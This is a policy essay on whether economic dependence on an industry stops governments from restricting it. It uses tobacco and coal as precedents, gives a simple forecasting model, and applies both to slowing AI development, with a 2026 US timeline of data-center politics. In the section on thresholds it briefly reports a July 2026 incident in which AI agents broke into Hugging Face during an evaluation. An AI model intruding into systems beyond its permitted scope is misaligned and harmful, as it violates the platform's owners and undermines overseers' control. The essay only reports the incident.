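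### The tobacco settlement

Tobacco shows how a government can become dependent on an industry by punishing it. In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. In 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies, which agreed to limit their advertising and make yearly payments forever. The other four states had already settled separately. The 50 states expected a total of $246 billion through 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*.

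Payments under the main agreement rise with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and fall almost in proportion to cigarette shipments. If shipments fell by 3% a year, a state would keep getting about the same number of dollars, and if they fell faster, it would get fewer.

States could also get the money early by selling bonds repaid from future settlement payments. For example, investors who want a 6% return would pay about $1.15 billion today for payments of $100 million a year for 20 years. If smoking then declines faster than expected, the investors lose money unless the state has promised to cover the shortfall. A state that sells all its payments without such a promise has less reason to protect cigarette sales afterward, but until the sale is complete it has a strong reason to keep the tobacco companies solvent.

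### When states helped Philip Morris

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the smokers would be paid if the appeal failed. Philip Morris said it couldn't afford both the bond and the roughly $2.6 billion it owed the states on 15 April.

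The threat immediately affected state budgets. Underwriters refused to complete one state's bond sale, and the case put in doubt California's plan to raise $2 billion and New York's plan to raise $4.2 billion, according to *State Tobacco Dependence*, an article republished by Reclaim Democracy.

Attorneys general, who had sued the tobacco companies a few years earlier, then filed a brief asking Byron to lower the bond. Christine Gregoire of Washington and 36 others signed it, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. They denied that they were protecting Philip Morris and said they were defending "innocent third parties," meaning the states and the people who relied on state programs.

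News reports differ on how many of the 37 signers represented states. Herald-Standard's *Multibillion-dollar lawsuit may spell delay in tobacco payments* counts 37 states and territories together. KSL's *Judge Slashes Bond Against Phillip Morris* counts 33 states, which would fit if the other four signers represented territories. But Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit* says 13 states were missing, which implies that 37 states took part. Either way, the share of states taking part was about two-thirds or more.

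Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion on 14 April, and Philip Morris said it would pay the states the next day (the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*). He restored the $12 billion bond in August after an appeals court objected, but the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September (KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*). In 2005 the same court threw out the whole judgment, so the smokers got nothing.

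The case only partly supports premise 2. California stood to lose the most, with $330.7 million expected that April according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, but it did not sign the brief. The attorneys general who did sign also threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. The attorneys general were also trying to protect a payment, and a smaller bond did not stop any state from raising cigarette taxes or banning smoking in restaurants.

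Philip Morris may also have exaggerated the danger. Jeffrey Harris, an economist at MIT, testified for the smokers that the company could raise its prices to pay for the bond. State officials had little time to check the company's claim, and they had to balance a budget.

Their brief warned that losing the money would harm programs to reduce youth smoking. But states had set aside only 4% of that year's settlement money for preventing tobacco use, according to figures cited in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*.

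### Governments that own cigarette makers

China's government depends on tobacco far more than any American state does. Its monopoly, China National Tobacco Corporation, makes nearly half of the world's cigarettes and shares its leadership with the agency that regulates the industry. In 2024 the industry produced about 1.6 trillion yuan ($220 billion) in taxes and profits, equal to roughly 7% of government revenue.

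Almost half of Chinese men smoke. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty two decades ago, and Beijing and other cities have banned smoking indoors, but the country has no comprehensive national ban. The regulator's conflict of interest is an obvious explanation. Cigarettes are also a common gift in China, so some of the resistance may come from smokers' habits.

Japan's government must by law own more than a third of Japan Tobacco. The finance ministry holds the shares, collects cigarette taxes and oversees the industry. When the health ministry proposed a national ban on smoking in restaurants, politicians who supported the industry weakened the proposal, and the 2018 law exempted many small bars and restaurants. Public ownership probably delayed and softened Japan's rules, but the share of Japanese men who smoke has still fallen from more than 80% in the mid-1960s to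 less than 30%.

### Why Americans smoked less anyway

According to national health surveys, 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 33% in 1980, 25% in 1995, 19% in 2010 and about 11% in 2023. The settlement payments have no obvious effect on this trend. The smoking rate fell by about a quarter between 1980 and 1995 and by about a quarter again between 1995 and 2010. It fell faster after that, when many smokers switched to e-cigarettes.

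Medical evidence came first. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in a 1964 report the US Surgeon General told the public that smoking caused it. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence, but doctors kept seeing patients with the disease. Research in the 1980s on secondhand smoke gave nonsmokers a reason to demand rules that protected them.

Local governments acted on that demand before Congress did. Cities, at first mostly in California, banned smoking in offices and restaurants and found that customers kept coming. Tobacco companies had influence in state capitals but couldn't send lobbyists to every city council, so they persuaded many states to bar cities from passing stricter rules. AI companies have asked Congress to limit state rules in a similar way.

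Lawsuits against tobacco companies succeeded only after states became the plaintiffs. Juries had often blamed individual smokers for choosing to smoke, but that argument didn't apply to states. The lawsuits also uncovered documents in which companies discussed how addictive nicotine was. After the 1998 settlement, the largest cigarette makers raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of the settlement, and some quit.

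### A brake that raises revenue

Cigarette taxes can reduce smoking and raise money at the same time, because most smokers keep buying when the price rises. Suppose people in a state buy 100 million packs a year at $8 each, including $1 of tax. The state collects $100 million. It then raises the tax to $2, which pushes the price up to $9, an increase of 12.5%. Economists typically find that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 4%, so sales fall by 5%:

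95 million packs × $2 = $190 million

The state nearly doubles its revenue while people smoke less. Even if sales fell by 20%, it would still collect $160 million. In 2009, the US government raised its cigarette tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01, and its yearly cigarette revenue more than doubled although sales fell. Britain's extra carbon charge also raised about £1 billion a year at its peak while pushing coal out of the electricity market.

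This is an important exception to premise 2. A finance minister who would oppose most limits on an industry may support one that pays for schools, because the government's dependence on revenue is then a reason to adopt the limit.

Tobacco taxes can reduce smoking for decades, but the revenue may also make a government reluctant to take stronger measures to end it. In 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have stopped anyone born after 2008 from ever buying cigarettes legally. A new government repealed it in 2024, before the ban took effect. Its finance minister had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

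A tax on AI chips or on the computing power companies use for training would work similarly. If companies bought $300 billion of chips a year and a 10% tax cut their purchases by a tenth, the government would collect $27 billion. It might lose some of that in income tax from AI staff and shareholders. The tax would be a poor way to prevent a single dangerous training run, since a rich company could pay it. Governments worried about catastrophic risk would still need safety rules or limits, and the tax would give them a financial reason not to impose a halt.

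### How AI differs from coal and cigarettes

Brakes on coal and tobacco had decades to work. Smoking was still common in the US forty years after the Surgeon General's report, and Britain took 34 years to cut coal's share of its electricity from 65% to zero. AI has changed much faster, so a brake on training that took as long to work could come too late to help.

AI equipment also becomes outdated faster than coal power stations. Britain's last four coal power stations were 43 years old on average in 2020, whereas companies replace AI chips every few years. If companies stopped buying chips for five years, much of their capacity would become obsolete even if no law banned its use. Businesses that had reorganized around AI might take longer to change back.

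People accept restrictions on a product more easily when they have a substitute. British households barely noticed when gas and wind replaced coal, and a smoker who quits saves money. A limit on training would leave people with the AI models they already use, but if using AI were banned, it would be much harder to replace, particularly once companies had lost the staff who used to do the work.

The harm from smoking was easy to recognize once doctors had explained it, because most people knew a smoker who had become ill. London's coal smoke killed about 4,000 people in a few days in December 1952, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act less than four years later. Climate change has been harder to act on because its effects are gradual and its causes are global. With AI, people can see data centers and job losses, but they can't see the risk of a future catastrophe. Measures to slow AI may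 therefore target the visible harms and leave the most dangerous systems alone.

Foreign competition matters least for tobacco, since a city that bans smoking in restaurants gets cleaner air whatever other countries do. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays most of the cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Still, many countries have acted alone, which is one reason Colgan and colleagues think domestic interests matter more than free riding. Officials also fear that slowing AI would let a rival country gain military or economic power. That fear doesn't depend on jobs or tax revenue, so it could keep them from slowing AI even after an AI crash.

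But competition can also weaken an industry at home. Cheap imported coal helped put British miners out of work, and by allowing this, the government unintentionally made later climate policy easier. If free Chinese models took customers from American companies, the US economy would depend less on those companies' profits, but officials might become more determined to protect the companies.

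## How to weigh dependence against backlash in a forecast

Governments protected banks, coal and tobacco for years and later restricted all three, so neither dependence nor public anger always prevails. Premise 4 is that as AI grows, the added dependence will discourage measures to slow it at least as much as the added hostility encourages them. To test this, a forecaster has to ask how fast dependence and hostility are each growing and how strongly officials respond to each.

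### A simple model

Let *h* be the chance that a government adopts a major brake in a given year:

*h* = *h*₀ × exp(*bS* − *dD*)

Here *h*₀ is the chance in the starting year, *S* is the rise in public demand for brakes since then, and *D* is the rise in dependence. The weights *b* and *d* measure how strongly officials respond to *S* and *D*. exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, so exp(0) is 1, exp(0.7) is about 2 and exp(−0.4) is about two-thirds.

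Suppose a forecaster measures *S* by the percentage of voters who would change their vote over AI, and sets *b* at 0.07. A 10-point rise in *S* then doubles the chance of a brake. She measures *D* by the percentage of GDP that a brake would cost in its first year, and sets *d* at 0.8. If *D* rises by half a point, the chance of a brake falls by a third.

Dependence fully offsets backlash if *h* stays at or below *h*₀. For that, exp(*bS* − *dD*) can't be more than 1, which means

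*dD* ≥ *bS*

With the weights above, a 10-point rise in *S* makes *bS* equal to 0.7, so the cost of a brake would have to rise by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.9% of GDP. A country could depend heavily on AI and still fail this test if its officials cared little about the cost, or if its dependence had stopped growing while public anger kept growing.

The table shows an invented example over three years. Each year, backlash alone would double the chance of a brake, and dependence alone would cut it by a third.

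| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | At least one brake in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Backlash alone | 5% | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| Dependence alone | 5% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 19% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding a brake in each year. With both forces, that is 0.95 × 0.933 × 0.911 = 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance of at least one brake. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any country.

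In this example, dependence cancels most of the effect of backlash, but a brake is still more likely than if nothing had changed, so premise 4 fails. Premise 4 would hold only if dependence halved the chance of a brake every year.

The formula works only while the chances are small. If backlash alone kept doubling the chance, it would reach 160% in the sixth year. A forecaster can avoid this by treating *h* as a rate and using 1 − exp(−*h*) as the yearly chance, which never exceeds 100%.

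More seriously, the formula assumes that dependence cuts the chance by the same proportion however angry people are. After a disaster, officials might stop worrying about share prices. Dependence and backlash can also affect each other. Voters who fear losing their jobs in a slowdown may ask for fewer restrictions on AI, but voters who see politicians deferring to AI companies may ask for more.

### Weaker brakes and different brakes

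Dependence can also lead legislators to weaken a brake by shortening it or exempting existing projects. A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the chance of a brake by the delay it would cause.

Suppose a major brake would delay the most dangerous AI systems by 12 months. If nothing changes, the expected delay over three years is 14% of 12 months, or 1.7 months. With both dependence and backlash at work, it is 19% of 12 months, or 2.3 months. But if dependence also leads legislators to weaken the brake until it delays those systems by only three months, the expected delay falls to about 0.6 months, a third of the 1.7 months expected if nothing changes. In that case premise 4 is false if it is about whether laws pass, but true if it is about how much they slow AI down.

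Dependence may also lead politicians to favor taxes over limits. A government that needs revenue has a reason to tax the industry, so *d* could be negative for a tax on chips but positive for a limit on training. Suppose dependence cuts the yearly chance of a training limit from 6% to 3% and raises the yearly chance of a chip tax from 6% to 12%. A forecaster who counts any major brake would see the total chance rise from about 12% to 15% and might conclude that backlash had outweighed dependence. Yet a training limit, which would probably delay dangerous systems more than a chip tax would, would be half as likely. A forecaster therefore needs separate values of *h*₀, *b* and *d* for each kind of brake.

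### A brake's length and its effect

A brake that lasts six weeks may delay dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company chose this delay itself, so it was not a brake, but a government could order the same thing.

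The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could find better methods and use them once pretraining began.

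Amodei called the same six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was comparing it with the gap between leading American AI companies, which is rarely more than a few months. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous system.

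A shorter measure can cause a longer total delay if companies have to repeat it. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

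Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

Limits on computing power would slow progress for as long as they lasted. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon," the length of the tasks it can complete. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year. A law that halved the growth of computing power for that year would allow only one and a half doublings, a delay of six months. The same calculation applies if the slowdown comes from a shortage of electricity or money.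 The calculation may overstate the delay if AI systems become good enough at research to make up for some of the missing chips.

These differences matter politically because the measures that delay dangerous systems most may not be the ones that harm the economy most. During a waiting period on research use, a company could still sell its new model to customers. The think tank IFP also proposes that, if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into running and applying AI, or into making further automation safer. Officials who worry about growth should find such measures easier to accept than a halt on data centers. But share prices might still fall if investors had bought shares expecting rapid improvement.

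Short delays also don't add up to a long one. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Someone who shares that view would prefer a 5% chance of a five-year delay to a certain delay of three months, although both have an expected delay of three months. The certain three months would be better for fixing a known security flaw.

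### Lags

Public anger often takes longer than dependence to affect the chance of a brake, although its effect is immediate in the three-year example. AI shares can fall within minutes of an announcement, but American voters choose a new House of Representatives every two years, and its members then need time to pass a law.

Suppose backlash takes an extra year to have its effect. The yearly chances become 5%, 3.3% and 4.4%, for a total of 12% over three years. This is below the 14% for a world where nothing changes, so premise 4 would hold for those three years even though officials eventually responded more strongly to anger. In the fourth year the chance would be 5.9%, above the initial 5%.

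AI may advance too quickly for voters to respond in time. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, whose winner will take office in January 2029. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher," able to replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. If both forecasts are right, AI companies could automate their research before the election changes who governs, though an executive order or a state law could still come sooner.

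Forecasts of AI progress have also changed faster than Congress usually acts. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2031 for a superhuman AI researcher. By August 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. A two-year delay between public anger and a new law would have seemed much less important under the 2031 forecast.

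*D* can lag as well, since businesses reorganize around AI more slowly than companies build data centers.

### Thresholds and crashes

The formula also assumes that any increase in public anger has some effect, but policy often changes only once support passes a threshold. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the US Senate, so a rise in support from 40 senators to 55 may change no law, while a further rise to 60 could change a great deal. A forecaster who estimated *b* from the rise to 55 would wrongly conclude that public opinion had no effect.

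Voters' attention may also have a threshold. A rise in dislike of AI might do little until people care about AI as much as they do about prices or health care. When McGuire wrote, AI was deeply unpopular but was not on Gallup's list of the issues Americans considered most important. Polls that cover only whether people like AI may therefore measure *S* poorly.

An accident could have a similar effect. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause or strict limits only if a major incident occurs in the next six months. He means one roughly ten times as severe as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

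Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that severe. After one, the government has a 40% chance of adopting a major brake that year, and otherwise it has a 2% chance. The overall chance is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

If dependence halves the chance in ordinary years, the total falls only to 4.9%. If it instead halves the chance after an incident, the total falls to 3.8%. So most of the protection dependence can offer would have to come from restraining officials in a crisis. Bills defeated in ordinary years are little evidence of whether dependence could do that.

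Dependence can also disappear suddenly. In the example with both forces, suppose AI shares and investment collapse before the third year, and officials see little left to protect. The chance of a brake that year rises from 8.9% to 20%, and the three-year total from 19% to 29%. The total could rise further if people who had lost savings or jobs became angrier at AI companies.

But the result depends on why AI crashed. In one scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, progress slows because developers run out of good training data and AI agents remain unreliable. The industry would then have less power to resist limits, but fewer people would be afraid of AI, and there would be less progress to slow. A crash caused by too much debt, while models were still improving quickly, would be a better opportunity for anyone who wanted a limit on training.

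### How published AI forecasts treat brakes

Many of the best-known forecasts of AI progress intentionally leave out efforts to slow it. Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown," and Jurkovic's median guess for superintelligence, early 2028, is for a world "without any slowdown interventions." This is a reasonable way to forecast what technology would allow. But readers often take such dates as predictions of what will happen, and read that way, they are too early if governments have a real chance of slowing AI.

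The AI Futures Project's main model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts for growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to AI research. The post lists limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as possible reasons the model's inputs might grow more slowly, but not regulation or public hostility. Lifland set his own median date about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

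The group's work treats AI companies' revenue as a sign of what AI can do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it as one way to estimate how close AI is to automating coding. The December 2025 post also extended the revenue trend from about $20 billion a year to $100 trillion by around the end of 2031, which would be most of the world economy, though the post gave this method only some weight. Governments would surely react to an industry of that size, but the extrapolation does not address whether they would protect it or restrain it, which is the question in premise 4.

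Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, includes the economic half of the entrenchment feedback but not the political half. Investment makes AI more capable, AI automates more work, output grows, and some of the extra output goes into more AI. A single benevolent planner decides how much to invest, aiming only to maximize the consumption of one representative household over time, so the model has no elections or lobbying. Because the household stands for everyone, the model doesn't separate voters who lose their jobs from shareholders who get rich. It also leaves out prices and interest rates, so a user couldn't work out how far a policy that slows AI would lower the price of AI shares. Epoch AI mentions that it might later add regulations against automating certain jobs, such as those of lawyers and judges.

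Scenarios can include more politics than these models can. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, includes both feedbacks. Shares rise by 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Weaker AI companies then ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because it has already won over the president. The White House offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the booming stock market.

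In this story, however, the government keeps going mainly because officials believe they would otherwise lose catastrophically to China, and dependence is at most a secondary reason. The simple model has no term for that fear, which could grow along with dependence. A forecaster who left it out might conclude that officials refused to slow AI down because of dependence when they had refused because of China.

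In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't evidence that such a delay is likely. But it shows that slowing the most dangerous development need not mean slow growth. The economy still expands extremely fast, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* points out. Nearly everyone in that world would depend on what AI produces. The two governments may be able to keep their limits partly because they agree on them before this dependence builds up.

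The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might have to come before an international agreement, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. A country acting alone would have to accept the economic cost without a promise that its rival would do the same.

Hardly any of this work estimates how likely a deliberate slowdown is. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, 2026) reports an estimate that a Swift Centre panel of forecasters made in December 2026. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts at almost every intellectual task) by a year or more. This includes voluntary slowing by companies, so the chance that government measures alone would cause such a delay may be lower.

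When Oscar combined the panel's answers, which also covered shorter and longer delays, with the AI Futures Project's dates, the median date for TED-AI moved back by 7 to 9 months. His calculation assumes that slowing is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Both feedbacks give reasons to doubt this, since faster growth would bring more dependence and more anger. Time also matters, because a government with a steady 5% chance each year of adopting a brake has about a 10% chance of doing so within two years but a 40% chance within ten.

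### Estimating the two weights

We can't work out *b* or *d* from the Swift Centre's 19% alone, because each forecaster's number already combines everything she thinks matters. It would be more informative to ask a panel for the chance of a national training limit by the end of 2028 if AI shares fell by half, and again if they did not. The difference between the two estimates would show how much the forecasters think dependence matters, although it could also reflect a change in public anger caused by the crash.

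Better evidence would have to come from comparing places. A researcher could record every serious proposal to slow AI in each American state, then check whether it passed, how long it took and how much legislators weakened it. She could measure *S* by the number of active local groups and by polls that ask whether AI would change people's votes. She could measure *D* by the shares of jobs, tax revenue and household wealth that a brake would put at risk. If, among states with similar public opinion, those with more to lose passed fewer brakes, that would be evidence for *d*.

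Such a comparison could still mislead, because a data center company may choose a state whose politicians already dislike regulation. Dependence would then seem to have stopped the state from acting. One remedy is to compare states by what they had before the AI boom, such as old fiber-optic cables or spare power lines, which attract data centers but probably have little to do with politicians' views on AI.

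Experiments with officials would avoid this problem. A researcher could show some legislators an estimate of lost revenue and others a poll of their own voters, then ask them all about the same bill. Differences in their answers would indicate the size of *d* and *b*. But it is much easier for legislators to tell a researcher they would vote for a bill than to vote for it while a large employer threatens to leave.

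National brakes are harder to study because there have been so few. Even if a country had a 45% chance of imposing one each year, there would be a 5% chance of it going five years without one. Such a gap is therefore only weak evidence that the annual chance is low, and it can't show whether dependence, weak public demand or something else was responsible.

*S* and *D* also tend to rise together, since AI's growth drives both. Suppose each rises by one unit a year. The exponent in the formula then rises by 0.3 a year whether *b* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.4, or *b* is 1.0 and *d* is 0.7. The two versions would produce identical records until something separated anger from dependence, such as a crash or a major accident. Their forecasts would then differ greatly. For example, if dependence vanished, the second version would predict a much larger jump in the chance of a brake.

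Evidence from other industries and from state legislatures can narrow the range of plausible weights, but the comparisons are imperfect. Governments had decades to respond to coal and tobacco, and a state that rejects a data center risks much less than a country that limits training. A careful forecaster would try several pairs of weights and report how much the forecast changes. She would also revise the weights after any sharp fall in AI shares, since officials' behavior in the following months would be some of the best evidence on *d*.

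## The United States in 2025 and 2026, compared with Europe and East Asia

Within about a month in late 2026, American voters restricted data centers in dozens of towns, AI shares fell sharply, and Congress passed a law that makes data centers easier to power. The dates mostly don't support the idea that officials hurried to protect the industry because they saw investors panic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
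|---|---|
| 16 September | The House votes 417–3 for a bill on data center power costs |
| 29 September | Trump promises never to "stifle" AI |
| Late September | Four senators promote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act |
| 6 October | Nvidia's share price peaks |
| 3 November | Voters side against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, and Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
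| 5 November | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 4.4% |
| 6 November | Trump declares himself "100% in favor" of AI |
| 19 November | Trump rejects "robust regulation" at an Asia-Pacific summit, and the Senate passes the Act |
| 20 November | The S&P 500 falls another 3.7%, and Nvidia falls 14% |
| 1 December | The House passes the Act |
| 3 December | Trump signs it |

### What officials did before the fall

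Trump spent much of 2026 trying to make data centers more popular. In March he announced a voluntary pledge by technology companies to protect households from higher electricity bills, and 23 governors and 55 utilities joined it in July. He told the governors and executives to win over their communities, saying, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it" (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). Boak and Daly warned that a slowdown in construction could derail one of the main drivers of US growth. So fear of losing AI investment was already part of the debate while AI shares were still rising.

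The House bill of 16 September would have required states to consider, but not to adopt, a federal standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said the bill did nothing meaningful about rising costs, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The bill's lead sponsors, Gabe Evans and Kathy Castor, were among their parties' most vulnerable members, and many of the Republicans who joined them were also in close races. The vote let them show concern before the election at almost no cost to the industry.

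The bill originally covered every very large user of electricity. When a committee narrowed it to data centers, the steelmakers' trade group dropped its objection. Once the bill no longer covered other heavy users of power, they apparently saw no reason to defend data centers.

On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He announced that the companies had signed a voluntary agreement on reviewing their own systems. He also said data centers would be "forced to go overseas or other locations" if local opposition continued. The president was making, on the companies' behalf, the threat to relocate that theories of structural power describe.

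Technology executives disagreed about the dangers of AI, so Trump was not simply repeating what the industry wanted. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had called that same month for leading companies to slow down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had asked for time to let safety measures catch up. Other executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, played down the danger. Trump sided with Huang's group and described AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place.

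### Why AI shares fell

Trump blamed the election results for the market's fall on 5 November, posting that it was one of the market's worst days and that Americans' 401(k)s, retirement accounts offered through employers, had "therefore" dropped. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) quotes both this post and the one that followed on 6 November, in which Trump wrote that "only foolish leadership" would refuse the riches AI brings. So Trump was already blaming supporters of limits on AI for a market fall before Congress had passed any limits.

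Some evidence supports his explanation. Shares in companies that supply data centers fell furthest. AMD, which makes chips, lost 17.3% that day, Nvidia lost 9.3%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses besides AI, lost between 2% and 4%. Investors who expected new limits on building would have sold in roughly this pattern.

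But investors who doubted that AI spending would pay off would have sold in the same pattern, and the timing doesn't match the election well. Voters had rejected data centers on 3 November, and most of the results were known the next morning. The Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November, its best day after a midterm election since 1982 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, closed that day about 7% below its October record, judging by Stanciuc's figures for the following day. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for AI, but the decline had begun weeks earlier.

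CoreWeave's 9.8% fall is also hard to explain by limits on building alone. The company rents out computing capacity, and a ban on new data centers should make existing ones more valuable. But it also borrows heavily to expand, so its shareholders could have been worrying about the cost of credit, or about growth that a ban would prevent.

Several other things had gone wrong for AI investors. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, which made borrowing for data centers more expensive. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists this alongside the election and the turmoil at Nvidia. Huang resigned in November over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. On 20 November Reuters reported that the financial regulator was examining Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's shares fell 14%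 that day despite strong earnings, and Anthropic's fell 8.5% on their first full day of trading (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026).

The Senate had passed the Affordability and Jobs Act the day before, but neither the vote nor Trump's repeated promises restored confidence. If fear of limits on data centers had been the main cause of the fall, a large vote for faster power lines should have helped. Perhaps investors already expected the Senate to pass the act, or were more worried about state limits, which the act would not remove.

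Between 6 October and 20 November, without any national limit on AI, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the S&P 500 lost 11.6%. If the $40 trillion in shares that American households owned fell as much as the S&P 500, households lost about $4.6 trillion. If they eventually cut annual spending by 2 to 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, the range economists use, they would spend $93 billion to $125 billion less a year, a noticeable loss of 0.3% to 0.4% of GDP.

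### What the Affordability and Jobs Act does

The Act is nearly 500 pages long and mostly concerns federal permits for energy projects in general. It speeds up decisions on power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits and makes it harder for a new administration to withdraw a permit. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, still calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to opening AI data centers. The Act also sets up a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers.

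The American Affordability and Jobs Act gives the federal government wider authority over power lines that cross state borders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). A data center may need electricity from a wind farm two states away, and a state in between could previously delay the line for years.

Utilities often spread the cost of a new line for a data center across all their customers, so households can end up paying for some of it. The part of the Act aimed directly at data centers makes them and cryptocurrency miners pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, has 90 days from the signing to propose rules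 for dividing these costs. That puts the deadline in early March 2027.

Data centers can pay less for transmission if they accept "non-firm" service, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). This service allows the utility to cut their supply when the grid is short of power. It could reduce the need for new lines, since utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest.

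### The case that the Act makes data centers pay

Heinrich, who helped write the Act, says it will "make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs." His office cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026) adds in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that states could use the money to lower bills for existing customers.

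An extra $35 billion over a decade would matter to households but would hardly slow AI. It comes to $3.5 billion a year across all data centers, less than 0.5% of the five largest cloud companies' expected capital spending in 2026.

Developers may even end up better off. Suppose a company has spent $20 billion on a data center that stands idle for a year because the power line isn't ready. If it borrowed the money at 8%, the delay costs it $1.6 billion in interest, before counting lost customers. It would save money by paying a few hundred million dollars more toward the line to open a year sooner. Although the charge discourages construction, the Act as a whole probably speeds it up.

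### The case that the Act is a covert rescue

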